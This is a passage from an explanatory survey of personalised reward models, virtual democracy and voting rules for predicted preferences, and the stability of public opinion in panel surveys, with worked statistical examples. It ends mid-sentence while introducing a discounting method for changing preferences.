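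Here c is the answer the person chose, r is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. Bose and colleagues represent each answer by an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward model for each person would need 4,096 weights.

Suppose there are two basis functions, one for detail and one for friendliness. A new user twice chooses an answer that scores 2 points higher for detail and 1 point lower for friendliness, then once chooses an answer that is 2 points friendlier and 1 point less detailed. With weight w on detail and 1 − w on friendliness, the utility gaps are 3w − 1 for the first two comparisons and 2 − 3w for the third. The likelihood is therefore σ(3w − 1)² σ(2 − 3w), which is highest at w = 0.69. If one answer in a new pair is 1 point more detailed and the other is 1 point friendlier, the user has a predicted 59 per cent chance of choosing the more detailed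 one.

After the first comparison alone, the best fit would have been w = 1, as if the user cared about nothing except detail. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a similar model but add a penalty for large weights, which limits such overreactions. They also choose each question according to what the person's earlier answers have left uncertain. If q is the difference between two answers' basis scores, the method looks for the pair with the largest value of

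$$\sqrt{q^{\top}H^{-1}q},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,q_sq_s^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p_s is the predicted chance that the first answer wins in question s, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. H is large in directions that earlier questions have covered, so someone who has only compared answers that differ in detail will next see two that differ in friendliness. With this method, 15 questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

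Shenfeld and colleagues report that about ten comparisons are enough to infer a person's weights. On simulated users, their method scored 77 per cent after 5 answers, 83 per cent after 10 and 85 per cent after 20. They call this score a win rate in one place and classification accuracy in another. But each simulated user had just two traits from a list of seven, which suits a model with a few basis functions. In a test with 28 volunteers, the system learned from 15 comparisons per person, and the volunteers then preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent).

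### Learning to read a person's answers

Other methods train a network to infer a person's preferences from their comparisons, with no fitting for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder that turns the comparisons into a probability distribution over a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the person. The reward model takes this vector and the answer it scores as inputs. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural process for a similar purpose. It encodes each comparison separately and averages the results, so it accepts any number of comparisons in any order.

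In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put the comparisons into a language model's prompt. They first train the model on over a million preferences of synthetic users so that it learns to infer a new user's tastes. In one version, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. With simulated users, this raised its win rate against an unpersonalised model from 82.6 to 90.3 per cent, close to the 90.9 per cent for a model given the user's true description.

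These methods can all be overconfident about someone who has given only three answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each person by a normal distribution that narrows as they give more answers. Clear answers count for more than ambiguous ones, and training pulls people's distributions towards types common in the population, much as partial pooling pulls estimates for small groups towards the average.

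| Method | How it adapts to a new person | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Fits K weights | 643 real users, about 4 comparisons each | 71.0% of choices predicted; shared model 61.0% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Fits K weights, chooses the questions | 28 volunteers, 15 comparisons each | Personalised answers preferred 67% of the time |
| Poddar and colleagues | Encodes comparisons as a latent vector | Two simulated types of user | 74.8% predicted; shared model 49.8% |
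| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Averages encoded comparisons | Two simulated types, 10 comparisons | 97.2% predicted; 75.2% with no comparisons |
| Singh and colleagues | Reads comparisons in the prompt | 50 real people, 11 questions each | Personalised answers preferred 68% of the time |
| Lee and colleagues | Encodes comparisons, then derives K weights | Real users from the same dataset as Bose and colleagues | 61.6% predicted; shared model 60.2% |

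The simulated results look much better partly because of how the researchers built the tests. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their two types of user agreed, so a shared model could do no better than chance.

Kobalczyk and colleagues work out how much agreement matters. Suppose half the users always choose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, and the two qualities are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Even the best possible method, after seeing one comparison, assigns a user to the wrong type with probability

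$$\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

A comparison reveals the user's type only if the two types disagree on that pair. Otherwise, the type has to be guessed, with even odds of being right. If ρ is −1, the types always disagree and one comparison is enough. If ρ is 0.7, they disagree on only a quarter of pairs, and the error rate after one comparison is 37 per cent. It falls to about 3 per cent after ten random comparisons if users never make mistakes. A questionnaire made up of pairs on which the types are known to disagree would need far fewer comparisons.

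The evidence from real people is weaker. Bose and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues found that low-rank reward modelling had a ten-point advantage over a shared model, but this disappeared when Lee and colleagues reran the earlier methods with a different, smaller language model. In the rerun, low-rank reward modelling predicted 59.7 per cent of new users' choices, and the shared model predicted 60.2 per cent. Differences in the language model or the training may explain this, but a developer can't count on gaining ten points from four comparisons.

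Another limitation is that Singh and colleagues left questions about values out of their human study, to avoid reinforcing people's biases, and asked about matters such as travel instead. A system that can predict what kind of holiday someone likes may still be bad at predicting their vote on a contested political question.

### Averaging the models or counting their votes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) is the best-known early proposal for virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their system learns a model of each visitor's preferences and combines the models to decide new cases.

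Running 1.3 million models would take a car too long in an emergency, so the system first combines them into one summary model. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes the usual method as averaging the models' parameters. For linear models, this produces the average voter from the earlier discussion of directions, so the system ranks options by average utility. Noothigattu and colleagues show that nearly all reasonable voting rules pick the same option when applied to the summary model, because the averaging has already resolved the disagreements between voters.

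Averaging people's preferences can give a minority less than its proportional share of influence. Suppose 70 per cent of people's preferences point east and 30 per cent point north. The average points 23 degrees north of east. If the questions are spread evenly over all directions, the minority wins 23/90, or 26 per cent, of those on which the groups disagree. If the groups' preferences are 150 degrees apart, the figure falls to 13 per cent, and if they are exactly opposed, the minority never wins. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this kind of averaging for two groups and also finds that the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes.

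Keeping the models separate makes other voting rules possible. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* treats models of whole countries as voters in a series of Moral Machine decisions, and tests rules that give each group influence over the whole series in proportion to its size. A group that loses one decision can have more say in a later one. The paper warns that these results don't make such models fit to automate moral decisions.

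The food-donation system WeBuildAI also models each voter separately. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how it decides which organisation, such as a food pantry or housing authority, should receive an incoming donation. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers who transport the food, and employees of the non-profit that runs the service. Each made roughly 100 pairwise comparisons of possible recipients, described by seven features such as distance from the donor and the date of the last donation. The resulting models predict about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. When a donation arrives, each voter's model ranks hundreds of organisations, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

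A hundred comparisons is a lot to ask of a chatbot user but manageable for a few stakeholders who will live with the results. The problem is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers, because seven known features describe each option.

### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors?

If a model predicts the choices of A's supporters correctly with probability a and those of B's supporters with probability b, and a share p of voters truly prefer A, the share of predicted votes for A is on average

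$$\hat p=pa+(1-p)(1-b)$$

If a model is equally accurate for supporters of A and B, and is right more than half the time, its errors shrink the majority but don't reverse it. At 62 per cent accuracy for both groups, about what Lee and colleagues achieved, a 70–30 majority for A becomes 55–45. But if the model is right about 62 per cent of A's supporters and 90 per cent of B's, A's predicted share falls to 46 per cent and B wins, a wrong result that becomes more certain as the number of voters grows.

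Accuracy can differ between the two camps even if the same method models everybody equally well, because it is harder to predict the order of options that a person values almost equally. Kahng and colleagues represent this with the Mallows model. Each voter has a true ranking σ*, and the probability of predicting a ranking σ is

$$P(\sigma\mid\sigma^*)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}$$

where d counts the pairs of options in the wrong order, φ is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ = 0.43, a prediction puts two neighbouring options in the right order 70 per cent of the time, and options three places apart 88 per cent of the time.

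Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example rank ten options, A to J. Sixty rank them in alphabetical order, and the other 40 do the same except that they put A last. On their true preferences, A beats every other option by 60 to 40. The 60 rank A and B next to each other, so on average the predictions will show only 42 of them preferring A. The other 40 rank B nine places above A, and the predictions almost never reverse that order. B therefore beats A by about 58 to 42 in the predicted vote, and any rule that follows the majority will pick the wrong winner.

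The Borda count picks B in both cases. B's true score is 840 to A's 540, and the expected errors change each option's score by less than one point per voter. Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any ε above zero, if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that the predicted scores reverse their order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. With ε = 0.5 and 20 voters, that bound is less than one in a million. The required gap is larger when the models are less accurate, and the proof doesn't give a practical value for it.

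Every rule with pairwise majority consistency, including Copeland's rule, provably lacks this robustness. Under these rules, prediction errors can probably reverse the ranking of two options even when the true margins are substantial.

This is an argument for Borda only if the right outcome is the one Borda would give on the true preferences. In the example, the errors made majority voting behave more like the Borda count, because a voter's preference between two options is predicted correctly more often when the options are far apart in that voter's ranking. Someone who thinks A should win because 60 people prefer it would need more accurate predictions rather than a different voting rule.

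Borda tolerates prediction errors, but near-copies of an option can change its result, which is a problem because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* therefore uses a form of instant-runoff voting, which near-copies don't affect. Like the single transferable vote, this rule counts first choices, so it depends on predicting people's favourites correctly. In the Mallows model with ten options and φ = 0.43, the predicted favourite is correct only 57 per cent of the time. Kahng and colleagues' two theorems don't cover instant-runoff voting, so it remains unclear how well the rule tolerates such errors.

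The theorem about Borda also assumes that errors are independent between voters, as its proof multiplies their probabilities. If all the models rely on the same basis functions or language model, a flaw in it can push everyone's predictions in the same direction. Suppose each voter's predicted score for an option has an error with standard deviation s, and any two voters' errors have correlation r. The average error over n voters then has the variance

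$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With s = 10 points and 100 voters, independent errors leave the average off by about 1 point. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors raises this to 4.6 points, and adding voters cannot bring it below about 4.5. A jury of a thousand such models would be about as reliable as five independent ones. Developers can measure the correlation by checking predictions against comparisons withheld from training, and may be able to reduce it by using different language models for different voters.

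### Voting on statements that a model writes

Virtual democracy can also help when nobody knows the options in advance. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). In their system, the Habermas Machine, the members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a personalised reward model predicts from each member's written opinion how that member would rank the statements. The Schulze method, a rule based on pairwise majorities, combines the predicted rankings.

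The participants then rank statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism to draft and rank new versions. Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, choosing them 56 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

The Schulze method belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found fragile. This fragility matters less here than in a fully automated vote, because the participants' own rankings can correct the order of the statements they see. But their rankings can't bring back a good statement that the predicted vote has already eliminated. The 56 per cent result is evidence for the whole system, including its ability to write clearly, so it doesn't show how much the predicted vote contributed.

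A single statement may poorly represent people who disagree with most of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish and colleagues, instead produces a slate of k statements for n people and assigns each person to one, with about n/k people per statement. It guarantees balanced justified representation, which treats any group of at least n/k people as large enough to deserve a statement. There can be no such group whose members would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rates their assigned statement below it.

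The process queries a language model in two ways. It uses discriminative queries to estimate how highly a person would rate a given statement, and generative queries to find the statement whose rth-highest rating within a set of people is as high as possible. In each round, the process sets r to about n/k, uses a generative query to get a statement for the remaining people, assigns it to the n/k who like it most, and removes them.

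To see why this works, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement at least 7 out of 10, but they all received statements they rate lower. At the start of the first round that removed any of them, the whole group was still present, so the generative query could have returned the statement they like. The query must therefore have returned a statement that everyone removed in that round rates at least 7. At least one of those people belongs to the group, which contradicts the assumption.

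The proof relies on generative queries that can cover everyone at once. With 2,000 people and ten statements, ten such queries are enough to guarantee representation. If each query can cover at most 250 people, any process with that guarantee needs about 3.5 million queries, and if each can cover at most 180, no number of queries is enough. A consultation too long for a language model's context window may therefore lose the guarantee, even if the model answers each smaller query perfectly.

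In a trial on chatbot personalisation, 93 of 100 participants said a slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. These self-reports are encouraging, but a person can feel well represented by a statement and still prefer another.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) assigns each statement a cost, which might depend on its length, and keeps the slate's total cost within a budget. It also allows for inaccurate queries. If estimated ratings are off by at most β and the generator's statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the guarantee applies to groups that could gain more than 2β + δ. The groups must also be larger by a factor of 1/(γμ), where γ and μ equal 1 for a perfect generator. If both are 0.8, the groups must be 56 per cent larger.

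Unlike Kahng and colleagues' theorem, this result doesn't require independent errors. But β has to cover the error for every person, so a model that badly misjudges one small minority can make the guarantee almost useless for everybody.

### Is a predicted vote better than a pooled reward model?

The strongest reason to prefer predicted votes is that they make the voting rule explicit. A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons gets something close to a Borda count without having chosen it, and can't easily tell who lost. With a separate model for each member, an auditor can rerun a decision under another rule, give some members, such as employees, less weight than others, such as recipients, or list the voters on the losing side. In simulations for *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, both the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could substantially change the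 result.

Checking that the votes were counted correctly doesn't show that the predicted preferences are right. The food-donation models use seven features that a volunteer can understand, but the basis functions of a chatbot's reward model have no built-in meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label theirs based on high- and low-scoring answers, and got plausible labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Such labels help an auditor, but they may not describe everything that affects a function's score.

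Predicted ballots can be especially risky for minorities, because errors concentrated among them can change the result. Suppose 44 of the 80 members of a majority group prefer B and 36 prefer A, while all 20 members of a minority prefer A. A wins a real vote by 56 to 44. If the models predict the majority perfectly but are right about only half the minority, no better than chance, B wins by 54 to 46. The models predict 90 per cent of the votes correctly, the same accuracy as in the food-donation system, but all their errors are among the minority, whose votes should have decided the result.

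Basis functions learned mostly from the majority could well cause such errors, because no mixture of them may fit a minority's preferences. A developer can check for this by measuring accuracy separately for each group, since the average figures for PRISM don't show these differences. Lee and colleagues' approach would also identify people whose preferences are still uncertain, so that the system can ask them more questions. Leaving those people out of the vote would make matters worse, because it would exclude the people whose preferences the models predict least well. A proportional rule doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the minority's share of influence to the preferences the models predict for that minority, even if the predictions are wrong.

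The more basic objection is that nobody has cast these votes. People who vote can read about the issue, talk to others and change their minds, and they know they are taking part in a decision. A model trained on their earlier comparisons leaves all of this out. Discussion can change which option wins, as it often did in the Deliberative Polls, so even perfect predictions of people's initial views may not match a vote held after discussion. Predicted votes don't prevent strategic behaviour either, since people can misreport their preferences in the comparisons that train the models.

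Defenders can reply that a real vote is rarely practical. A food bank can't hold an election for every donation, and a chatbot's users can't vote on each answer. Without virtual democracy, an employee or a pooled reward model would make these decisions, and the people affected would have even less influence. This argument is good when decisions are frequent and low-stakes and people have agreed to be modelled. It is much weaker for a law or a constitution, where a real vote is possible and the result's legitimacy depends partly on people's consent.

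Even for routine decisions, the members can hold some real votes to check the predicted ones. If they voted on 100 randomly chosen cases and the real winner matched the predicted one in 95, the estimated agreement rate would be 95%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The members could also check the other five cases to see whether the same people keep losing predicted votes that they win in real ones.

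## Do group preferences stay stable long enough to be learned?

Predicted votes and reward models both rely on answers that people gave in the past. If a group's answers have changed since then, it matters why, because some changes make the old data useless and others don't. Suppose 55 per cent of a group supported a proposal last year and 50 per cent support it now. Sampling error aside, there are four possible causes:

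| Cause | What happens if the same people answer again later | Effect on the group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Random response error, such as misreading the question | They go back to their usual answers | Small in a large group, because the errors mostly cancel out |
| Temporary shift, such as a reaction to the news | They go back to their usual answers | Moves for a while if many people react in the same way |
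| Lasting change in individuals | They keep their new answers | Moves and stays there, unless opposite changes cancel out |
| Change in who belongs to the group | They answer as they did before | Moves and stays there |

Two surveys of different people can't separate these causes. A panel survey, which involves interviewing the same people several times, can separate lasting changes from the rest. It is less able to separate random errors from temporary shifts, because people return to their usual answers after both.

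### Do people have opinions to learn?

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse argued that many survey answers don't express an opinion. He used a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

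Answers from the first interview also predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that the public consists mainly of people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. This "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

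If 30 per cent of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer by coin toss, 65 per cent will take the same side twice, which matches the 13 in 20 that Converse found. Nobody could then correctly predict more than 65 per cent of people's next answers, however much data they had.

Critics replied that people can have stable attitudes and still give unstable answers, because survey questions measure attitudes badly. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, trace this argument to a 1975 paper by Christopher Achen. Suppose everyone leans towards one side and gives the answer that matches their leaning 77 per cent of the time. Then, as before, 65 per cent will take the same side twice. If the two sides are equally large, a third interview can't distinguish the two explanations, since under both of them 47.5 per cent of people will give the same answer all three times.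 A good fit to Converse's model is therefore weak evidence that most people have no opinion.

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, so that errors in single questions would cancel out. They concluded that the apparent instability came from measurement error. Averaging reveals stable differences between people, but it doesn't show that everybody has an opinion. In both versions of the example, the correlation between two interviews is 0.30 for one question and would be 0.81 for the average of ten similar ones.

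A better test is whether some people's answers are less stable than others'. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it, so he didn't think the questions caused the instability. But *Static stability and evolving constraint* modelled measurement error in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found stable policy preferences among both more and less politically sophisticated people. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 23 per cent of the variance in answers to random error and 76 per cent to real differences between people. Measurement error probably explains much of the instability Converse saw, although some people surely make up answers to questions they have never thought about.

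### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person's answer y changes from one interview to the next:

$$\text{settled dispositions: } y_{it}=U_i+\nu_{it}\qquad\qquad \text{active updating: } y_{it}=y_{i,t-1}+\nu_{it}$$

Here i is the person, t is the interview, and ν is whatever affects the answer on that occasion. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline U, and each influence disappears before the next interview. In the active updating model, each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer.

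It takes three interviews to tell the models apart. Suppose somebody answers 2 on a five-point scale and then 4. If the person is updating, the best guess for the third answer is 4. If the person has a settled disposition, the first two answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_{i3})=\alpha+\beta\left[\varphi\,y_{i2}+(1-\varphi)\,y_{i1}\right]$$

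The parameter φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and moves towards 1 if people make lasting changes. β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if everyone answers at random.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

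One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been errors or temporary shifts, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number may be about twice as high, because the expected 129 will include some people who really changed their minds, but it is still small. By their count, lasting change was below 1 per cent for most questions and never above 5 per cent.

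Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ because the wording of the question stayed the same while the government people were judging changed. In the panel interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, the president changed between the first and second interviews, and φ was 0.95. In the 2006 to 2010 panel, the president changed just before the last interview, and the earlier answers barely predicted the last ones, with a β of 0.10. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, Barack Obama was president throughout, and φ was only 0.57.

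Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were declaring support for gay marriage. So did answers about habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun. Young people changed more than older ones on some questions. On political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30.

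This method misses a change in group preferences when everyone's answer moves by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs the change and φ stays at 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, dealt with this by also modelling the average answer in each interview. They analysed the panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. A simpler model, in which neither individuals' baselines nor the group's average changes over the four years, fitted 83 per cent of the combinations acceptably.

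On 69 of the questions that all three panels answered, the evidence favoured settled dispositions in every panel. It favoured updating in every panel on only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

### What longer panels show

Four years may be too short to detect slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels lasting up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. However, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Even if everyone moved that far in the same direction, a group split 50–50 would be only about 53–47 a decade later.

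Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much people change, since almost everybody changes a little over a long enough period. They divided the lasting differences between people into those that existed when the panel began and those that arose during it. Across 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, change during the panel was common but usually accounted for only a small part of these differences. American college graduates changed less than people without a degree.

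Attitudes can stay stable through large shocks. In *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) examined nine American and European panels that together covered the 2008 recession, Brexit and the refugee crisis. People's views on immigration hardly moved, and the small changes soon faded. They suggest that such events may instead make immigration matter more to voters. A group could then switch parties without changing its mind about any policy, so stable attitudes don't guarantee stable choices between options that combine several issues.

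### The group can change when its members don't

A group's overall response can stay stable even when its members' answers change. Suppose that 30 per cent of a large group have fixed opinions, with four fifths of them in favour of a proposal, and the other 70 per cent toss a coin at each survey. About 35 per cent of the group will switch sides between any two surveys. Overall support stays at about 59 per cent because the coin tossers always split about evenly. A method that predicts the group's response distribution can work well here, while one that predicts each member's vote will often be wrong.

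The result can also move although nobody changes their mind. If r is the share of the group that new members have replaced, support changes by

$$p_1-p_0=(1-r)(s_1-s_0)+r\,(j-l)$$

where s₀ and s₁ are the levels of support among people who stayed, j is support among those who joined and l is support among those who left. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults are replaced over a decade, with 80 per cent support among the young people who reach adulthood and 30 per cent among the people who die. Overall support then rises by 10 points even if everybody else gives the same answer as before.

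Opinion on both gay marriage and marijuana shifted considerably in the United States. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, whereas support for legalising marijuana changed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Generational change is easier to anticipate, because a survey that records age already shows how the next generation differs.

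Some groups replace their members much faster than a country does. Everyone aged 18 to 29 leaves that age group within twelve years, so a survey of it from twelve years ago describes people who are now 30 to 41. If a chatbot's user base doubles in a year, at least half of its users are new, and they may want different things from the early adopters.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' answers to the same survey questions over time. It covers 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each pair giving one country's answers to one question in two different years between 1985 and 2022, usually the oldest and newest available. The difference within each pair is measured by Wasserstein distance, scaled to a maximum of 1. A quarter of the pairs differed by no more than 0.03, another 53 per cent by less than 0.10, and the remaining 21 per cent by 0.10 or more.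 For comparison, Suh and colleagues' best fine-tuned model had an average error of 0.094 on OpinionQA. The questions are different, but this suggests that an old survey of the right group will often be about as accurate as a good prediction made without one.

The most common answer is more stable than the share of people who give each answer. Among the pairs whose distribution had shifted, 68 per cent had the same most common answer in both years. In Bangladesh, the share of people who said that army rule was a "very bad" way to govern the country fell from 70 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 2018. It was still the most common of the four answers, so a plurality vote would have had the same winner in both years.

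### Do language models keep up with opinion?

If language models could predict how opinion changes, synthetic respondents could update an old survey. Saha and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, by asking them to predict the answers for both years in a pair. They first removed the quarter of questions and countries that each model had the least knowledge of.

Among pairs that differed by more than 0.03, both predictions were closer to the same year's real answers in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, while each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15 per cent. Ordinary inaccuracy explains part of this. About 71 per cent of these pairs differed by less than 0.10, and when two real results are that close, an error of similar size can easily put both predictions nearer to the same one.

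Other results show more directly that the models predicted too little change. Depending on the model, the two predictions were identical for 10 to 56 per cent of the shifted pairs. When they differed, the gap was typically smaller than the real one, and the shortfall was largest where opinion had changed most. The models were, however, more likely to predict the direction correctly for large changes than for small ones. On questions about democracy, both predictions were accurate for 71 per cent of the stable pairs but only 17 per cent of those with a large shift.

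Adding the year to the prompt improved predictions about as often as it worsened them. It helped with the older year when opinion had changed greatly, so the models made some use of the date.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, came to similar conclusions with four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten measures from the World Values Survey to place 40 countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45 to 68 per cent of the movement. Six countries had moved one way and then turned back, and the models reproduced this reversal in four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

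When the prompt didn't mention a year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This probably exaggerates how out of date the models are. There are no surveys after the latest one, so any error that shifts the best match away from it shifts it to an earlier one and counts as a lag.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that models were closest to the most recent of three waves of the World Values Survey. This is compatible with the other two studies. Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest wave fitted best on average across countries, but two of their four models best matched an earlier wave in most countries.

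Models can also be too up to date for the survey they are compared with. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that a synthetic panel overestimated people's use of digital media, but that most of the overestimate disappeared when the researchers compared the panel with a survey from a more suitable year. Media habits change quickly, so a gap of a few years matters more for them than for religious beliefs.

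Election campaigns are a harder test because opinion can change within weeks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses predictions collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine model versions in the main comparison overestimated how many people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was around 60 per cent, about 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and less consistent, and internet access didn't reliably improve the predictions.

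These were 2024 models, and the prompts asked about voters in a future exit poll, but some of the polls covered all adults. The main comparison also averaged each model's predictions over time, so it is better evidence that the models got the overall level wrong than that they missed particular changes. Even so, a recent poll would have been a better guide to Harris's popularity.

### How long can a small sample last?

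An old survey result is worth keeping as long as opinion has changed by less than the error of an affordable new survey. If the old result was precise and the true share has since moved by d to p, a new random sample is more accurate on average only if it has more than p(1 − p)/d² people. When opinion is now evenly divided, this threshold is 625 people for a change of 2 percentage points, 100 for a change of 5 and 25 for a change of 10.

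If the old sample was small, a moderate change in opinion adds little to its error. A random sample of 25 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points in an evenly divided group, and a later shift of 5 points raises the typical error only to about 11. For a sample of 1,000, the same shift raises it from 1.6 points to 5.2. Someone who has asked only 25 people should usually focus on asking more people before checking whether the answers are out of date.

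The panel evidence suggests that a sample of a broad adult population can remain useful for years if the question is about general attitudes to gender roles, race, civil liberties, trust or immigration. The population's attitudes can still change slowly as generations replace each other, so a sample should include adults of all ages and record their ages.

Samples go out of date much sooner when the question refers to something that can change, such as the current government, the level of public spending or the respondent's finances. They are also unreliable for issues on which political leaders are changing sides, for new technology and for groups whose members change often. A larger sample doesn't help in these cases, because it gives a more precise estimate of an opinion people may no longer hold.

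How long an estimate stays useful also depends on what it is used for. If it is used to choose between A and B, and 80 per cent of the group prefer A, a shift of 10 points leaves A the winner, but if only 51 per cent do, a shift of 2 points is enough to change the result. A small shift can also change the result under a Borda count or any other rule when two options are nearly tied.

Preferences between chatbot answers may be less stable than the attitudes in these panels. A person's taste for short, frank answers might last for years, but comparisons collected from one model cover only the answers that model gave. A later model may give kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

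## How can a learned preference function follow preferences that change?

A developer who keeps collecting answers while preferences change has to decide how much of the older data to use. Old answers make the sample larger, but they describe what people used to prefer.

### How far back to look

Suppose a pollster puts the same yes-or-no question to 100 randomly chosen people every year, and support rises by 2 percentage points a year. The pollster estimates current support by averaging the last ω years. When opinion is about evenly divided, one year's result has a variance of 0.0025, and averaging ω years divides this by ω. But the average answer is (ω − 1)/2 years old, so if opinion moves by δ a year, the estimate lags behind by (ω − 1)δ/2. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

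$$\mathrm{MSE}(\omega)=\frac{0.0025}{\omega}+\left(\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}\right)^2$$

| Years in the window | Variance | Squared lag | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 3.9 points |

A three-year window is best here. If opinion moved by half a point a year, the best window would be six years. At 5 points a year it would be two years, and at 10 points a year the pollster should use only the latest survey. Larger surveys also shorten the best window, because old answers then add less. With 1,000 people a year and a drift of 2 points, two years is best.

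The pollster rarely knows the rate of drift, and small samples estimate it poorly. The difference between two yearly samples of 100 people has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect a real change of 2 points. Fitting a straight line to ten years of results would reduce the mean squared error to about 0.0009, but only if opinion kept moving at the same rate. A reversal, like those in some countries in the World Values Survey, would make the line misleading.

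### Discounting old comparisons

A three-year window gives full weight to a two-year-old answer and no weight to a three-year-old one. Exponential discounting reduces an answer's weight gradually, multiplying it by a constant γ between 0 and 1 for each period that passes. In the polling example, halving the weight every year gives the same mean squared error as the three-year window.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to chatbot training. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the utilities can change over time, and estimate the current reward function r by minimising

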